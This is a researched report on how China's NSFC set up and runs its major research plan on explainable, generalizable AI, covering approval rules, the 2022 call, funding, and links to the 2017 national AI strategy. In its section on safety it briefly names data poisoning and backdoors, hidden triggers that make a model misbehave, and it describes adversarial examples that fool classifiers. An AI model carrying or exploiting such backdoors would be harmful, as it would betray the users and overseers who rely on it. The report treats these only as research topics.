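# How China's National Natural Science Foundation set up its research plan on explainable, generalizable next-generation AI

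## How NSFC creates and runs a major research plan

"Explainable and Generalizable Next-Generation AI Methods" (可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法) is a Chinese funding plan for basic research on artificial intelligence. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the state body that funds such research through competitive grants, approved it in 2021 and opened it to applicants in 2022. The plan funds scientists who study why deep learning works, build new methods and apply them in other sciences.

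In the plan's name, "explainable" (可解释) means that people can understand why a model gives a particular output. English versions translate 可通用 as "generalizable", which a machine-learning reader will take to mean that a model trained on one set of examples also does well on new ones. Chinese has a separate word for that statistical sense, 泛化. 通用 means usable for many purposes, so a 可通用 method carries over from one field or task to another. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects* (2025), that year's call under the plan. The translation uses "general purpose" for 通用 where the word describes large models, and "generalization error" for the statistical idea.

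NSFC was founded in 1986. Its annual accounts, *2025 年度部门决算* (2026), show that it spent about 63.8 billion yuan and funded 58,777 projects in 2025. CSET's translators describe it as an organization under the Ministry of Science and Technology, and its official duties include drafting national basic-research policy with that ministry. In its 2026 notice to applicants, *关于2026年度国家自然科学基金项目申请与结题等有关事项的通告* (2026), NSFC also places itself under the leadership of the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Communist Party body.

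NSFC's Department of Interdisciplinary Sciences runs the AI methods plan. Most of NSFC's science departments follow disciplines, such as mathematics and physics, chemistry, or life sciences, but NSFC set up this one, its ninth, in November 2020 for research that falls between the others. *探索中前行的交叉科学发展之路* (戴, 杜 and colleagues, 2021) gives the department leaders' reasons for creating it: interdisciplinary proposals win grants less often, young researchers who take them on risk their careers, and reviewers from a single discipline struggle to judge the results. The department's divisions also cut across disciplines, and one of them covers AI by name. However, the AI methods plan is under the code for the division that works from mathematics, physics and chemistry, which hints at the kind of AI research NSFC had in mind.

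### What a plan must show before NSFC will start it

A major research plan (重大研究计划) is a cluster of projects under one scientific goal, normally run for eight years. NSFC has used the format since 2001. The procedure comes from NSFC's *国家自然科学基金重大研究计划管理办法* (2015), 58 articles of management rules in force since 1 July 2015. Article 9 sets seven conditions:

1. The research direction fits the national science and technology plans and NSFC's own priority areas.
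2. There is a good case for giving the field special weight within Chinese basic research as a whole.
3. The core questions are fundamental, forward-looking and interdisciplinary.
4. The scientific goal is clear and testable.
5. The field has a good base of earlier work and the basic research conditions it needs.
6. It has a sizeable body of strong researchers, among them several scientists with influential work at the international frontier.
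7. The plan should raise the field's overall standing markedly by international standards.

The first condition requires every major research plan to fit national plans, so the AI methods plan's fit with the State Council's 2017 AI strategy is weak evidence that the strategy gave rise to it. The fifth and sixth conditions require a field to already have researchers and results, so NSFC does not use these plans to start a field from nothing.

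### From a concept to an approved plan

One of NSFC's own science departments formally proposes a major research plan. After consulting scientists widely, the department writes a concept (立项设想) and submits it to its expert advisory committee. The concept then goes to NSFC's executive meeting (委务会议), which considers more concepts than it can approve. Members cast ballots with their names attached, and a concept needs more than half the votes to pass.

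A concept that survives gets a drafting group of experts, whom the department brings together to write the full proposal (立项建议书). This has to cover:

- the reasons for the plan, its overall goal and its core questions
- existing Chinese work, research conditions and teams
- the framework, the duration and the budget
- suggested names for the two groups that will run the plan

An enlarged executive meeting then votes again, by recorded ballot and with the same threshold. A yes vote approves the plan and creates both groups. One of these, the guiding expert group, must then turn the proposal into an implementation plan (实施规划书) with detailed research content and a year-by-year spending schedule, which NSFC must also approve. Later calls and evaluations are based on the implementation plan.

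The process involves two votes and three documents, and NSFC's rules do not require it to publish any of them. NSFC must publish the annual guide at least 30 days before applications open. It must also publish basic details of applications and grants, and the final reports of completed projects. As with other major research plans, an outsider can therefore read every call the AI methods plan has issued and still not know who wrote the concept, what the drafters promised or how the votes went.

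*国家自然科学基金委员会交叉科学部成立、发展与展望* (戴, 张 and colleagues, 2022), written by department staff, describes a mixed system for finding topics that began in 2021. Scientists suggest topics, staff derive topics from national strategy, and people from several fields debate a topic until they agree on it. The paper cites the AI methods plan as a successful example. This is the department's account of its own work, and it does not name any scientist who suggested the topic.

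Since then the department has issued open calls for concepts. The June 2025 call, NSFC's *关于征集 2026 年度交叉科学部重大类型项目拟立项领域建议的通告* (2025), set the budget at 200 million yuan and the period at 2027 to 2034. A year later, NSFC's *关于征集 2027 年度交叉科学部重大类型项目立项建议的通告* (2026) kept the same budget and moved the period to 2028 to 2035.

Proposers begin the form that came with NSFC's 2025 call, *国家自然科学基金重大研究计划立项设想*, by describing the state of research in China and abroad. They then explain why the plan is urgent and necessary and how it relates to the state's other science and technology programmes. After that, they set out overall and interim goals, core questions, a management model, a project layout for each year, expected results and an annual budget. The first proposer's biography can be up to 600 characters long, and up to eight others can sign.

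The 2015 rules do not list the form's question about other programmes among the contents of a full proposal. In AI it is an obvious question, because the science ministry runs a large AI project of its own. Similarly, NSFC's 2025 guide requires grant applicants who have taken part in related state programmes to explain how the new project differs from and connects to the old ones. The form dates from four years after the AI methods plan was approved, however, so whoever proposed that plan may have filled in a different one.

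### The people who run it and the grants they steer

The guiding expert group (指导专家组) has seven to nine members from different institutions and fields, none older than 65. NSFC wants its membership to stay stable, and the head and deputy head may leave midway only for reasons beyond their control. Besides writing the implementation plan, the group proposes research directions for each annual guide, sits on the panels that choose projects, follows the projects' progress and drafts reports on the plan. 戴 and colleagues thought this collective design by senior scientists distinguishes a major research plan from NSFC's "major projects" (重大项目), which are a different type of grant.

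A management group works alongside the scientists who provide the plan's direction. Its members are NSFC staff from the lead department and any other departments involved. The head of the lead department chairs the group, which handles administration and exercises NSFC's formal powers.

Under Article 15 the money goes out in four kinds of grant:

- **Cultivation projects** (培育项目) are for clearly novel ideas that still need to find their point of attack. They usually last three years.
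- **Key support projects** (重点支持项目) go to teams with a strong record, on work that matters to the plan's overall goal. They usually last four.
- **Integration projects** (集成项目) come later, once earlier grants have shown which directions are promising, and concentrate the best teams on those.
- **Strategic research projects** (战略研究项目) pay for the expert group's own surveys, seminars and tracking of projects.

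The AI methods plan's 2025 call offered about 400,000 yuan in direct costs for a cultivation project, about 3 million for a key support project and 8 to 12 million for an integration project. There is almost no competition for the strategic grant. In *２０２２年度交叉科学部基金项目评审工作综述*, 赵, 申 and colleagues (2023) recorded one application and one award for it in 2022, and the same for the department's other major research plan.

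The lead applicant must have experience of basic research and a senior professional title, which excludes postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from that role. This is quite restrictive in AI, where graduate students do a lot of the work.

### Who chooses the projects

Each application first goes to at least five outside specialists, whom NSFC picks at random from the relevant fields. Applicants can name up to three people they don't want as reviewers. NSFC ranks the applications on the written reviews and sends the better ones to a panel of at least 13 people. Most of the panel comes from the guiding expert group, whose head or deputy head chairs the meeting. Applicants for key support and integration projects have to defend their proposals in person. The panel votes by secret ballot, and a project needs the support of more than half of those present.

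The rules allow two exceptions to the usual selection process. If reviewers disagree on a project, it can still pass with a two-thirds vote, provided at least two panel members sign a recommendation for it. If the expert group thinks a project needs special arrangement, a member can suggest it and the group decides at a separate meeting of its own. The rules don't mention an outside panel or a ballot for this second route. NSFC makes the final funding decision in every case.

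An obvious concern is that the same few people write the implementation plan, propose each year's directions and then judge who gets the money. On a panel of the minimum size, 13, seven members of the expert group could carry an ordinary vote without any outsider's support, and all nine could reach a two-thirds majority.

NSFC guards against conflicts of interest mainly through Article 16. Members of the expert group may not apply for the plan's grants or join anyone else's application while they serve, except for strategic research projects. Article 57 also applies NSFC's general recusal and confidentiality rules to reviews and evaluations. NSFC's instructions for applicants, *重大研究计划项目申请书填报说明* (2019), still included the Article 16 ban four years later.

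This ban deals with the crudest problem, experts voting money to themselves, but it leaves some gaps. The largest concerns integration projects, which receive the largest grants. A member who wants one only has to leave the group before applying. The rules set no waiting period, whereas a researcher who drops out of a funded project can't apply again for a year. An ordinary member could spend several years helping to decide which directions deserve integration funding, resign, and then apply under one of them. The head and deputy can't do this because they aren't allowed to resign. The ban also doesn't cover the people who wrote the concept or drafted the full proposal, unless they join the group. At the concept stage, the department's 2025 notice barred current members of its advisory committee from proposing major projects, but not major research plans.

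Recusal rules can't prevent bias that comes from scientific preferences. Nine scientists who believe in one approach to AI can write a guide that favours it and choose projects accordingly, without a conflict of interest in the usual sense. But a coherent plan needs people with a view of the whole, and the randomly chosen outside reviewers do control which applicants reach the panel. The 2015 rules also allow, but don't require, NSFC to seek suggestions more widely. In NSFC's *关于征集“集成芯片前沿技术科学基础”重大研究计划2025 年度项目指南建议的通告* (2024), the expert group and the management group for its integrated chips plan asked the scientific community at large to suggest directions.

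### Evaluation, and whether the rules still hold

NSFC evaluates each plan twice, halfway through and at the end. Each time, the guiding expert group first assesses its own work, and then a separate panel gives its verdict. Nobody with a current project under the plan may sit on that panel.

Under the rules, NSFC relies on the mid-term evaluation when it approves the next phase and its budget. The evaluators look at how the expert group has laid out the plan, what progress it has made, how far it has met its goals and how the integration work is going. At the end, they judge the original design, the results, the people trained and the use of the money. The expert group also has to write a report on what research should come next. 戴 and colleagues, who were department staff, acknowledged a weakness in this process, a long-standing habit of caring a great deal about approving projects and much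 less about carrying them out.

The 2015 rules are probably still in force, although related rules have changed. A revised parent regulation on the fund took effect on 1 January 2025, as China Daily's *China revises regulations concerning use of natural science fund* reported, and in December 2025 NSFC revised its rules for ordinary investigator-led grants, issued as NSFC's *国家自然科学基金面上项目管理办法* (2026). No similar revision for major research plans has been found. The department's 2026 call for concepts still defines a major research plan almost word for word as Article 2 does. The AI methods plan's 2025 guide also has the same limits on partner institutions as Article 17, which are two for the smaller grants and four for integration projects.

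Under NSFC's 2026 application rules (*申请规定*), the parent regulation and the annual guide override any older management rule that conflicts with them.

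## The first call in 2022: the reasons given and the research requested

NSFC gave its public reasons for the AI methods plan in the first two paragraphs of the plan's first annual guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南*. In the first paragraph, NSFC said it wanted the plan to serve major national strategic needs, build a new system of AI methods, strengthen basic research and training, and support China's dominant position (主导地位) in a new round of international competition in science and technology.

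CSET's translators rendered that phrase as "leading position" in NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the "Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects"* (2023) and as "dominant" position in NSFC's 2025 guide. The Chinese word was 主导 in 2022, 2025 and 2026, so the stronger English probably reflects a translator's choice rather than a change of policy. Every major research plan has to promise to raise China's standing in its field, so some line like this was almost obligatory. Still, 主导 suggests setting the direction for others, which is more than the rules require.

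### The faults in deep learning and the proposed remedy

In the second paragraph, NSFC credited deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks on large sets of examples, with important breakthroughs. It then listed four problems: the models are hard to explain, fail on adversarial examples, need a lot of data and computing power, and have little theory behind them.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to fool a model. *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence"), a 2020 paper by Zhang Bo, Zhu Jun and Su Hang of Tsinghua University, describes one. The network Inception v3 correctly classified a photograph of the Alps with 94.39% confidence. After ten rounds of calculated changes, too small for a person to notice, it labelled the picture a dog with 99.99% confidence.

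The same paper connects this weakness to the lack of explainability. In another network, the researchers found a unit that responded most strongly to part of a bird's head. It also responded to doctored pictures of people, horses and beer bottles, which the network then classified as birds. During training, the network had learned to detect a recurring fragment of the pictures, which nobody could have known from its answers alone.

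NSFC proposed fusing rules with learning, aiming to end the "black box" state of current algorithms and produce general methods for different fields and for speech, images and video. The guide does not define "rules". In older, symbolic AI, rules are explicit statements that a person can read, such as "if the patient has these symptoms, consider this infection". In the scientific parts of the call, the nearest equivalent is a physical law written as an equation.

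Combining the two approaches makes sense because a system that works from written rules can show its steps and doesn't have to learn from thousands of examples what people already know. But Zhang, Zhu and Su noted that existing symbolic methods could only solve deterministic problems in structured settings with complete information, and that people still had to extract most of the knowledge from raw data by hand. A combined system could therefore have the weaknesses of both approaches as easily as their strengths, and NSFC did not explain how to avoid this.

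NSFC also left out the problem of computing power when it restated the problems as the plan's scientific goal, though it kept robustness, explainability and dependence on data. Several of the research directions mention efficiency, but none sets a target for reducing the computing power needed for training.

### Three core scientific questions

NSFC organized the plan around three questions, the first of which is why deep learning works. NSFC asked researchers to study how models depend on their hyperparameters (settings people choose before training, such as the number of layers or the size of each training step) and to develop theories of approximation, generalization error and convergence.

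These three theories deal with different sources of error. Suppose that R(f) is the average error of a function f on new data, and that f* is the best possible function. Let f_F be the best function that a given type of network can represent, f_n the one that fits the training examples best, and f̂ the one that training actually delivers. Then a standard way to split the excess error is:

R(f̂) − R(f*) = [R(f_F) − R(f*)] + [R(f_n) − R(f_F)] + [R(f̂) − R(f_n)]

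The first bracket is the approximation error, which is large if no network of this type can come close to the right answer. The second comes from having only a limited sample, and researchers try to bound it with theories of generalization. The third depends on whether and how quickly the training algorithm converges, meaning that it settles on a good solution. A network can fail for any one of these reasons while doing well on the other two.

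The plan takes its name from the second question. NSFC wanted new methods that combine rules with learning and are accurate, explainable and usable across fields without large amounts of labelled data. It also wanted the databases and training platforms that such methods would need.

The third concerns the use of these methods in science. NSFC asked for new physical models and algorithms, open-source scientific databases and libraries, and demonstrations on complex scientific problems. Science is also useful for developing the methods, because it already has reliable rules, in the form of physical laws, to combine with learning.

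### The twelve research directions

For the smaller, exploratory cultivation projects, NSFC listed six directions, and each application had to cover all or part of a single one:

1. Representation and generalization theory. Researchers would work out what various networks can approximate, including transformers, the design behind today's language models, and check the theory on real data.
2. Training dynamics. This is largely the study of the "loss landscape", the way a network's error rises and falls as its internal parameters change. Topics include where the low points lie, whether they connect, and what happens when a network has far more parameters than it seems to need.
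3. Differential equations. Machine learning would help solve them, including inverse problems, where one infers causes from observed effects. Researchers could also use the equations to design and analyse networks.
4. AI that fuses data and knowledge. The aim is to join machine learning with symbolic computing and so overcome the unexplainability of neural networks. One suggested topic is pre-trained models with knowledge built into them.
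5. Safe and reliable AI. This covers privacy, deliberate attacks on models, and learning from noisy or unfamiliar data.
6. Scientific computing. Machine learning would speed up calculations such as numerical solutions of the Schrödinger equation, and link physical processes that run at very different scales.

The six directions for key support projects, the larger grants for established teams, are closer to engineering. Three continue the scientific theme. One is a platform for simulating molecules and materials, with hardware and software designed together. Another concerns combustion, from the atomic scale up to turbulence in supersonic flow, with aerospace engines as the named application. The third would combine designing a shape with analyzing its physical performance, which current industrial software handles separately.

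Two more directions are about data. NSFC wanted a single AI framework for video, speech, language, three-dimensional point clouds and geographic data, and a system, with its own query language, for storing and searching huge collections of unstructured data. The last direction is privacy-preserving deep learning, which includes computing on encrypted data without decrypting it and publishing datasets that meet the anonymization standard in China's Personal Information Protection Law.

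Seven of the twelve directions are in mathematics or scientific computing, counting the two on theory. NSFC described the key support topics as suggestions, "including but not limited to" those listed, which gave the teams on these projects, who received the most money, the most freedom to choose other topics.

### The numerical targets

The call sets measurable targets in only a few of its key support directions. The general framework should reach the same accuracy with at least 10,000 times fewer samples and handle at least three types of data. The data-management system should work with at least three levels of detail in the data. When datasets are anonymized for publication, models should lose no more than 1% of their accuracy.

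A 10,000-fold cut would reduce ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition, to 1,400 pictures. Zhang, Zhu and Su described the full collection as 14 million pictures in 20,000 categories, so the cut would leave about one picture for every 14 categories. No method could learn all the categories from those pictures alone. NSFC presumably had in mind systems that bring in knowledge from elsewhere, either as rules or through earlier training on other data.

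However, the guide does not specify a task or a baseline, or whether data from earlier training count. If they don't, the target is much more reasonable, because a model already trained on millions of pictures might need only a handful of labelled ones for a new task. The core question on new methods mentions *labelled* data, which suggests that earlier training data don't count. The 1% limit is also ambiguous, since NSFC did not say whether it meant one percentage point or one hundredth of the original accuracy. This leaves evaluators a lot of discretion in deciding whether a project has met the targets.

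### The money

NSFC planned to fund about 20 to 25 cultivation projects at roughly 0.8 million yuan each, and 6 to 8 key support projects at roughly 3 million yuan each. Direct costs would total about 34 to 44 million yuan, or 4.7 to 6.1 million dollars at the rate of 7.2 yuan to the dollar that CSET's translators used.

A cultivation grant comes to about 270,000 yuan (some $37,000) a year for three years, and a key support grant comes to 750,000 yuan (just over $100,000) a year for four. These sums suit mathematicians and small research groups, but they would cover little of the cost of training a large general model. They therefore fit the emphasis on theory better than they fit the ambition to build a general framework for every kind of data.

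### How far this is AI safety funding

One direction in the plan for explainable and robust AI has "safe" in its title, but the Chinese word, 安全 (anquan), means both safety and security. The title does not by itself show that the plan is a safety programme. Jeff Ding, a political scientist quoted in Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024), said it is sometimes unclear which meaning is intended in a Chinese policy document.

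The topics listed under this direction are mostly about security, and the rest are about ordinary reliability. Researchers could work on cryptography and on federated learning, in which several parties train a model without pooling their raw data. They could also study data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the training examples, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The direction also includes reliability on out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs unlike those in training, and the use of causal reasoning to make decisions more robust.

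Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) offers a useful yardstick. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, sorted Chinese research on the most advanced models into four broad areas:

- alignment, which means controlling what AI systems tend to do and making their actions beneficial
- robustness to outside disturbance
- monitoring, which includes tests for dangerous abilities and attempts to explain a model's internal behaviour
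- systemic safety, which covers wider risks such as cyberattacks and scientific misuse

The 2022 call clearly covers robustness, and it covers part of monitoring through backdoors and explainability. NSFC did not ask for work on aligning AI with human intentions, on testing for dangerous abilities or on catastrophic risk. The research direction on privacy falls largely outside Concordia AI's definition, which excludes data security.

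NSFC did not divide the budget by direction. If it had spread each type of grant evenly across the directions, the safe and reliable AI direction would have received about 2.7 to 3.3 million yuan, or 8% of the total. Adding the privacy direction would bring the share to a sixth. The selection principles give priority to original research, new AI methods and applications in science, and don't favour safety.

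The total could arguably also include the theory directions and the fusion of data with knowledge. Work on why networks generalize, or on what happens inside them, could help people control much stronger systems later, whatever its original motive. Fu Jie, a researcher interviewed by Sixth Tone, treated his own work on interpretability as safety research, and Ding thought that security work can be a building block for dealing with more advanced AI.

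NSFC justified explainability as a way to fix a technical weakness and did not mention harm to people. Much of the theory it requested is about approximation and training. In January 2024, after NSFC had issued two calls under the plan, Sixth Tone reported Concordia AI's view that China had not yet made a major state investment in safety research, even counting NSFC grants. That spring, Concordia AI also found that Chinese work on interpreting the most advanced models lagged behind other kinds of safety research, partly because much of the interpretability work used smaller models. The plan's first grants had been running for little more than a year by then, so these assessments are weak evidence about what the grants produced.

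NSFC wrote the AI methods plan's first call before ChatGPT came out, and the call did not directly ask for research on AI governance, safety or alignment. In 2024, NSFC's information sciences department set up a separate special programme on data science and AI, and its aims included stronger research on AI governance and safety. *2024 NSFC Special Program "Frontier Exploration in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence"*, NYU Shanghai's notice to its researchers, lists topics that include the controllability of models and "Alignment with Ethical Values".

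### The resemblance to "third-generation AI"

The solution proposed in the call closely resembles one that Zhang, Zhu and Su had proposed two years earlier. They described symbolic AI as the first generation, which used knowledge, algorithms and computing power, and neural networks as the second, which used data instead of knowledge. A third generation would combine knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power, making AI explainable and robust.

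They described two ways to build it. One keeps a separate space for symbols, to roughly imitate human reasoning, and uses knowledge to map the network's output into that space. The other turns everything into vectors, lists of numbers that a neural network can process, and tries to fix the flaws in deep learning itself. They weren't sure that either would work, since people understand little about the brain and deep learning might have limits that better algorithms can't remove. They recommended pursuing both.

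Their paper also gives a concrete example of putting human knowledge into training, something the NSFC guide lacks. The group trained a network to minimize

L = −log p(y | x, h) + λ · L_I(φ(x), s)

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. The second penalizes the network when its internal features, φ(x), don't match understandable topics, s, that the researchers had extracted from text. The number λ sets the weight of the second penalty relative to the first. A network trained this way should have features that a person can name, which makes it easier to trace the reasons for a decision.

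Zhang, Zhu and Su argued for fusing "data-driven" and "knowledge-driven" AI, and NSFC's call used the same two terms as the title of a cultivation direction. NSFC had also funded their paper through an earlier grant for international cooperation.

But the paper has nothing like the call's long list of work on differential equations, molecules and engines, and the call leaves out the brain-like design that takes up much of the paper. The two documents also differ on theory. NSFC called the theoretical basis of deep learning weak, whereas Zhang, Zhu and Su wrote that its learning theory had a solid mathematical foundation. They added that the guarantees depend on plentiful, complete and noise-free data, which real problems rarely supply, so the disagreement is partly one of emphasis. Still, it would be odd for NSFC to change this point if it had been working from their paper.

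No available source shows that the paper influenced the plan. NSFC did not cite the paper or name its authors in the call. *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Zhu and Su, 2023), the English version, came out after the first call but still credits only the earlier grant.

The idea was also widely shared by 2022, so whoever drafted the plan could have picked it up from many places. Xinhua's *Chinese university aims to bring trust, resilience to next-generation AI* (2019) reported that Zhang had publicly made the same complaints about explainability and robustness when Tsinghua opened a new research centre, and that he said researchers there had been discussing AI's future since 2014. Elsewhere, *The Duality of Data and Knowledge Across the Three Waves of AI* (2021) used "third wave" for the same combination of symbolic and statistical methods. A few months after NSFC's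 call, a survey of the field, *Towards Data-and Knowledge-Driven Artificial Intelligence* (2022), described the combination as a "widely recognized" route to the next generation of AI.

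## What links the plan to the 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan

Explainable AI was also an aim of Chinese state policy well before 2022. The State Council, China's cabinet, included it in the New Generation AI Development Plan (新一代人工智能发展规划), the national strategy released on 20 July 2017. The AI methods plan was probably, in a loose sense, one of the ways China carried out that strategy. But NSFC didn't say so in the first call, and five of the call's twelve research directions have little to do with the 2017 text.

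### Goals, theory and money in the 2017 plan

The 2017 plan covers everything from chips to courts, elder care and national defence. DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, published an English version, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), within two weeks. The State Council set goals for three dates:

| Year | Research goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
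| 2020 | Technology and applications level with the world's advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, and some technologies and applications leading the world | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications leading the world overall | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

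The State Council admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms. It listed eight areas of theory to work on. Five of them, including swarm intelligence and the control of unmanned vehicles, were close to application. It hoped the other three (advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing) might change the paradigm of AI.

The 2017 plan covers explainability under advanced machine learning, where the goal is AI with "high interpretative and strong generalization capabilities", in DigiChina's translation. This looks very similar to the name of the AI methods plan in English, but less so in Chinese, where the 2017 plan uses the statistical term 泛化 and NSFC's title uses 通用.

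A list of research topics in the 2017 plan contains a better match. The State Council wanted new methods that combine data-driven with knowledge-guided AI, which is roughly the remedy NSFC proposed five years later. English readers could easily miss this, because DigiChina's translation, "data-driven and knowledge-driven AI methods," omits the word for combining them. The same item includes mathematical models for 通用人工智能, which could mean general-purpose AI or, as it usually does in Chinese now, artificial general intelligence.

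In a passage on safety supervision, the State Council also listed explainability among the properties that testers should learn to measure. NSFC's first call has no similar passage.

The State Council designed a "1+N" structure to pay for the research. The "1" was a new major project on basic theory and shared technologies, under the Ministry of Science and Technology. The "N" covered AI work under other state programmes, including the National Key R&D Programme, the megaprojects on chips and software, and parallel projects on brain science, quantum computing and big data. The State Council also wanted private money, from angel investors to the capital markets.

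NSFC was part of the "N" in the 2017 plan's "1+N" group of AI projects. In a single clause, the State Council told it to increase support for interdisciplinary research at the frontier of AI and for free exploration (自由探索). The AI methods plan fits the first part of that instruction quite well but not the second, because free exploration normally means that scientists pick their own topics, whereas NSFC told applicants in 2022 that the plan would give research "strategic" direction. The State Council also can't have been referring to NSFC's Department of Interdisciplinary Sciences, which NSFC only created in 2020.

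### What NSFC wrote and what it did

NSFC's 2022 call cited China's major strategic needs in AI but did not name the 2017 plan. The education ministry, by contrast, opened its plan for universities, *高等学校人工智能创新行动计划* (2018), by saying that it was implementing the State Council's notice issuing the 2017 plan. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) describes the industry ministry's action plan for 2018 to 2020 as one of several documents adding detail to the 2017 plan.

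The science ministry also stated directly, in *科技部关于发布科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南的通知* (2021), that it was launching its own AI project to implement the 2017 plan. It began *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南* and the 2021 and 2022 guides of the same name the same way.

NSFC's silence about the 2017 plan is limited evidence against a link, because its internal documents are not public. Every major research plan has to fit national plans, and the 2017 plan was the obvious one for an AI proposal to cite. The drafters may well have cited it in the concept or the full proposal and seen no need to repeat this to applicants.

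The State Council wrote in 2017 that the main developed countries were trying to seize dominance 在新一轮国际科技竞争中, "in the new round of international science and technology competition". NSFC used the same eleven characters in 2022 to describe the dominant position it wanted for China. The drafters may have had the 2017 text in front of them, but officials often reuse this sort of phrase, so the resemblance is weak evidence of copying.

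NSFC did respond to the 2017 plan by creating a first-level application code for AI in 2018, according to China Science Daily's *为人工智能打造应对现实世界复杂变化的理论方法体系* (2026). Applicants choose a code to place their proposal in a scientific field, and AI previously had no first-level code of its own. In 2019, Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University applied for an innovation research group, a type of team grant, to study machine learning in open and changing environments. His was the first such group that NSFC funded under the new code.

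This is good evidence that NSFC followed the State Council's lead on AI, even though the newspaper reported the motive eight years later. It is much weaker evidence about the AI methods plan. NSFC told applicants to that plan to submit under one of the interdisciplinary department's codes and to add up to five other codes describing their research.

NSFC had also discussed its AI priorities at the 194th Shuangqing Forum (双清论坛), held in Changsha on 2 and 3 December 2017, less than five months after the State Council released its plan. At these forums, NSFC staff and invited scientists consider what to fund. Fifty-four experts and more than 20 young researchers attended, along with staff from NSFC's policy bureau and four of its science departments. Wu Fei and colleagues (2018) reported on the forum in *人工智能的回顾与展望* and gave the 2017 plan as the forum's background. Three of them worked in NSFC's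 information sciences department.

Their criticism of deep learning closely resembles that in the 2022 call. They described it as a "black box" that relies too heavily on labelled data, makes poor use of logic and prior knowledge, adapts badly to change, is easy to attack and gives results that are hard to explain. They wanted new theories to combine knowledge, data and feedback.

By the end of 2017, people at NSFC had already made the diagnosis behind the 2022 plan, but the 19 funding directions that Wu and colleagues proposed for the next five years are very different from the plan's research programme. Several are about the brain or brain-like hardware, four are about process industries such as steel and chemicals, and one is about online teaching. The list does include new statistical learning theory and models that people can understand better, but nothing on how neural networks approximate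 functions, on differential equations or on simulating molecules.

The forum's report and the 2017 plan may also share a source. Wu and colleagues described five AI trends that correspond to the State Council's five main fields, and cited a 2016 article on "artificial intelligence 2.0" by their co-author Pan Yunhe.

### How much of the research overlaps

The AI methods plan's second core question, on new methods, has the most in common with the 2017 plan. The State Council's text also includes explainability, combining data with knowledge, and learning from small samples, as well as privacy-protecting learning, which became a key support direction in 2022. The wording differs slightly on combining data with knowledge, where the State Council used "knowledge-guided" (知识引导) and NSFC used "knowledge-driven" (知识驱动).

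The question of why deep learning works is less clearly grounded in the 2017 plan. The State Council asked for research on statistical learning theory and the mathematics behind AI algorithms, which is broad enough to include this question. But it didn't say that deep learning's success needed explaining, or mention approximation or convergence.

AI for science, the subject of NSFC's third question, is mostly missing from the 2017 plan. The State Council wanted neuroscience, psychology, mathematics and other disciplines to help improve AI, while NSFC wanted AI to help physics, chemistry and engineering. The main exceptions are medical, such as using AI in genomics and drug development. The 2017 plan has nothing like NSFC's requests for work on the Schrödinger equation or supersonic combustion.

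NSFC also left out most of the distinctive topics in the State Council's list. The first call has no direction on swarm intelligence, human-machine hybrids, unmanned systems, brain-inspired computing or quantum computing. These omissions matter more than the matches, because the 2017 plan names so many topics that almost any AI programme would match some of them.

Most plausibly, the 2017 plan made AI a national priority and gave NSFC a ready justification for a large programme, which scientists then filled with their own research interests, especially in mathematics and scientific computing. This is an inference from the published texts.

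### The science ministry's AI project

The ministry's "Science and Technology Innovation 2030: New Generation AI" major project was the "1" in the State Council's structure. The ministry held a kick-off meeting for it in November 2017, according to *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan* from USITO, a trade group for American technology companies in China. The central government also set up an office to promote the 2017 plan across fifteen ministries and departments.

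The ministry's guides for 2020 to 2022 show how much larger this project was than NSFC's:

| Year | State funding | Research tasks | Topics closest to the AI methods plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 560 million yuan | 22 | New neural networks, explainable machine learning |
| 2021 | 534 million yuan | 21 | Causal theories of generalization and explainability |
| 2022 | 472 million yuan | 16 | "More general" AI theory, AI for science, explainable foundation models |

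In 2022 the ministry's budget was 11 to 14 times what NSFC planned to spend on direct costs in its first call. Much of the ministry's money was for engineering in areas such as chips, steelmaking and container ports. The ministry also required applicants for most of the applied tasks, but not for basic theory, to bring at least two yuan of other funding for each yuan from the state.

Within basic theory, the two programmes were closer in size. In 2022 the ministry set aside 40 million yuan for young scientists in this area, enough for up to eight projects of at most 5 million yuan each. NSFC's whole first call totalled about the same.

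The ministry had also identified most of these problems two years before NSFC. In the first task of its 2020 guide, it said that neural networks depended on large numbers of labelled examples, lacked robustness, were not explainable enough and used energy inefficiently. NSFC's 2022 list was nearly the same, but added weak theory. To solve these problems, the ministry wanted networks modelled on particular brain circuits, while NSFC wanted to combine learning with rules. The ministry also asked for a smaller cut in labelled examples, an order of magnitude (usually about tenfold) compared with NSFC's 10,000-fold.

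In 2021 the ministry instead requested theories of generalization and explainability based on cause and effect. A network may learn to recognize cows partly by the grass behind them, then fail on a picture of a cow on a beach. If researchers can remove such accidental associations, the model should work better on new data, and its outputs should be easier to explain.

The overlap had grown by 2022, when the task for young scientists was about "more general" (更为通用) AI theory, using the same word, 通用, as NSFC's title. The ministry had used this wording in its May draft, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南建议* (2022), a month before NSFC took its first applications. The dates are too close to suggest that either body copied the other.

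The ministry's final guide, from August 2022, also included a shared platform for scientific computing. Researchers would use it to solve standard equations of fluid flow and electromagnetism at least twice as efficiently as with traditional numerical methods. NSFC had asked for machine-learning solutions to the same kinds of equation. The ministry also wanted explainable foundation models (general models that developers adapt to many tasks) and systems that could train foundation models with more than 100 billion parameters. NSFC's first call did not mention models of that size.

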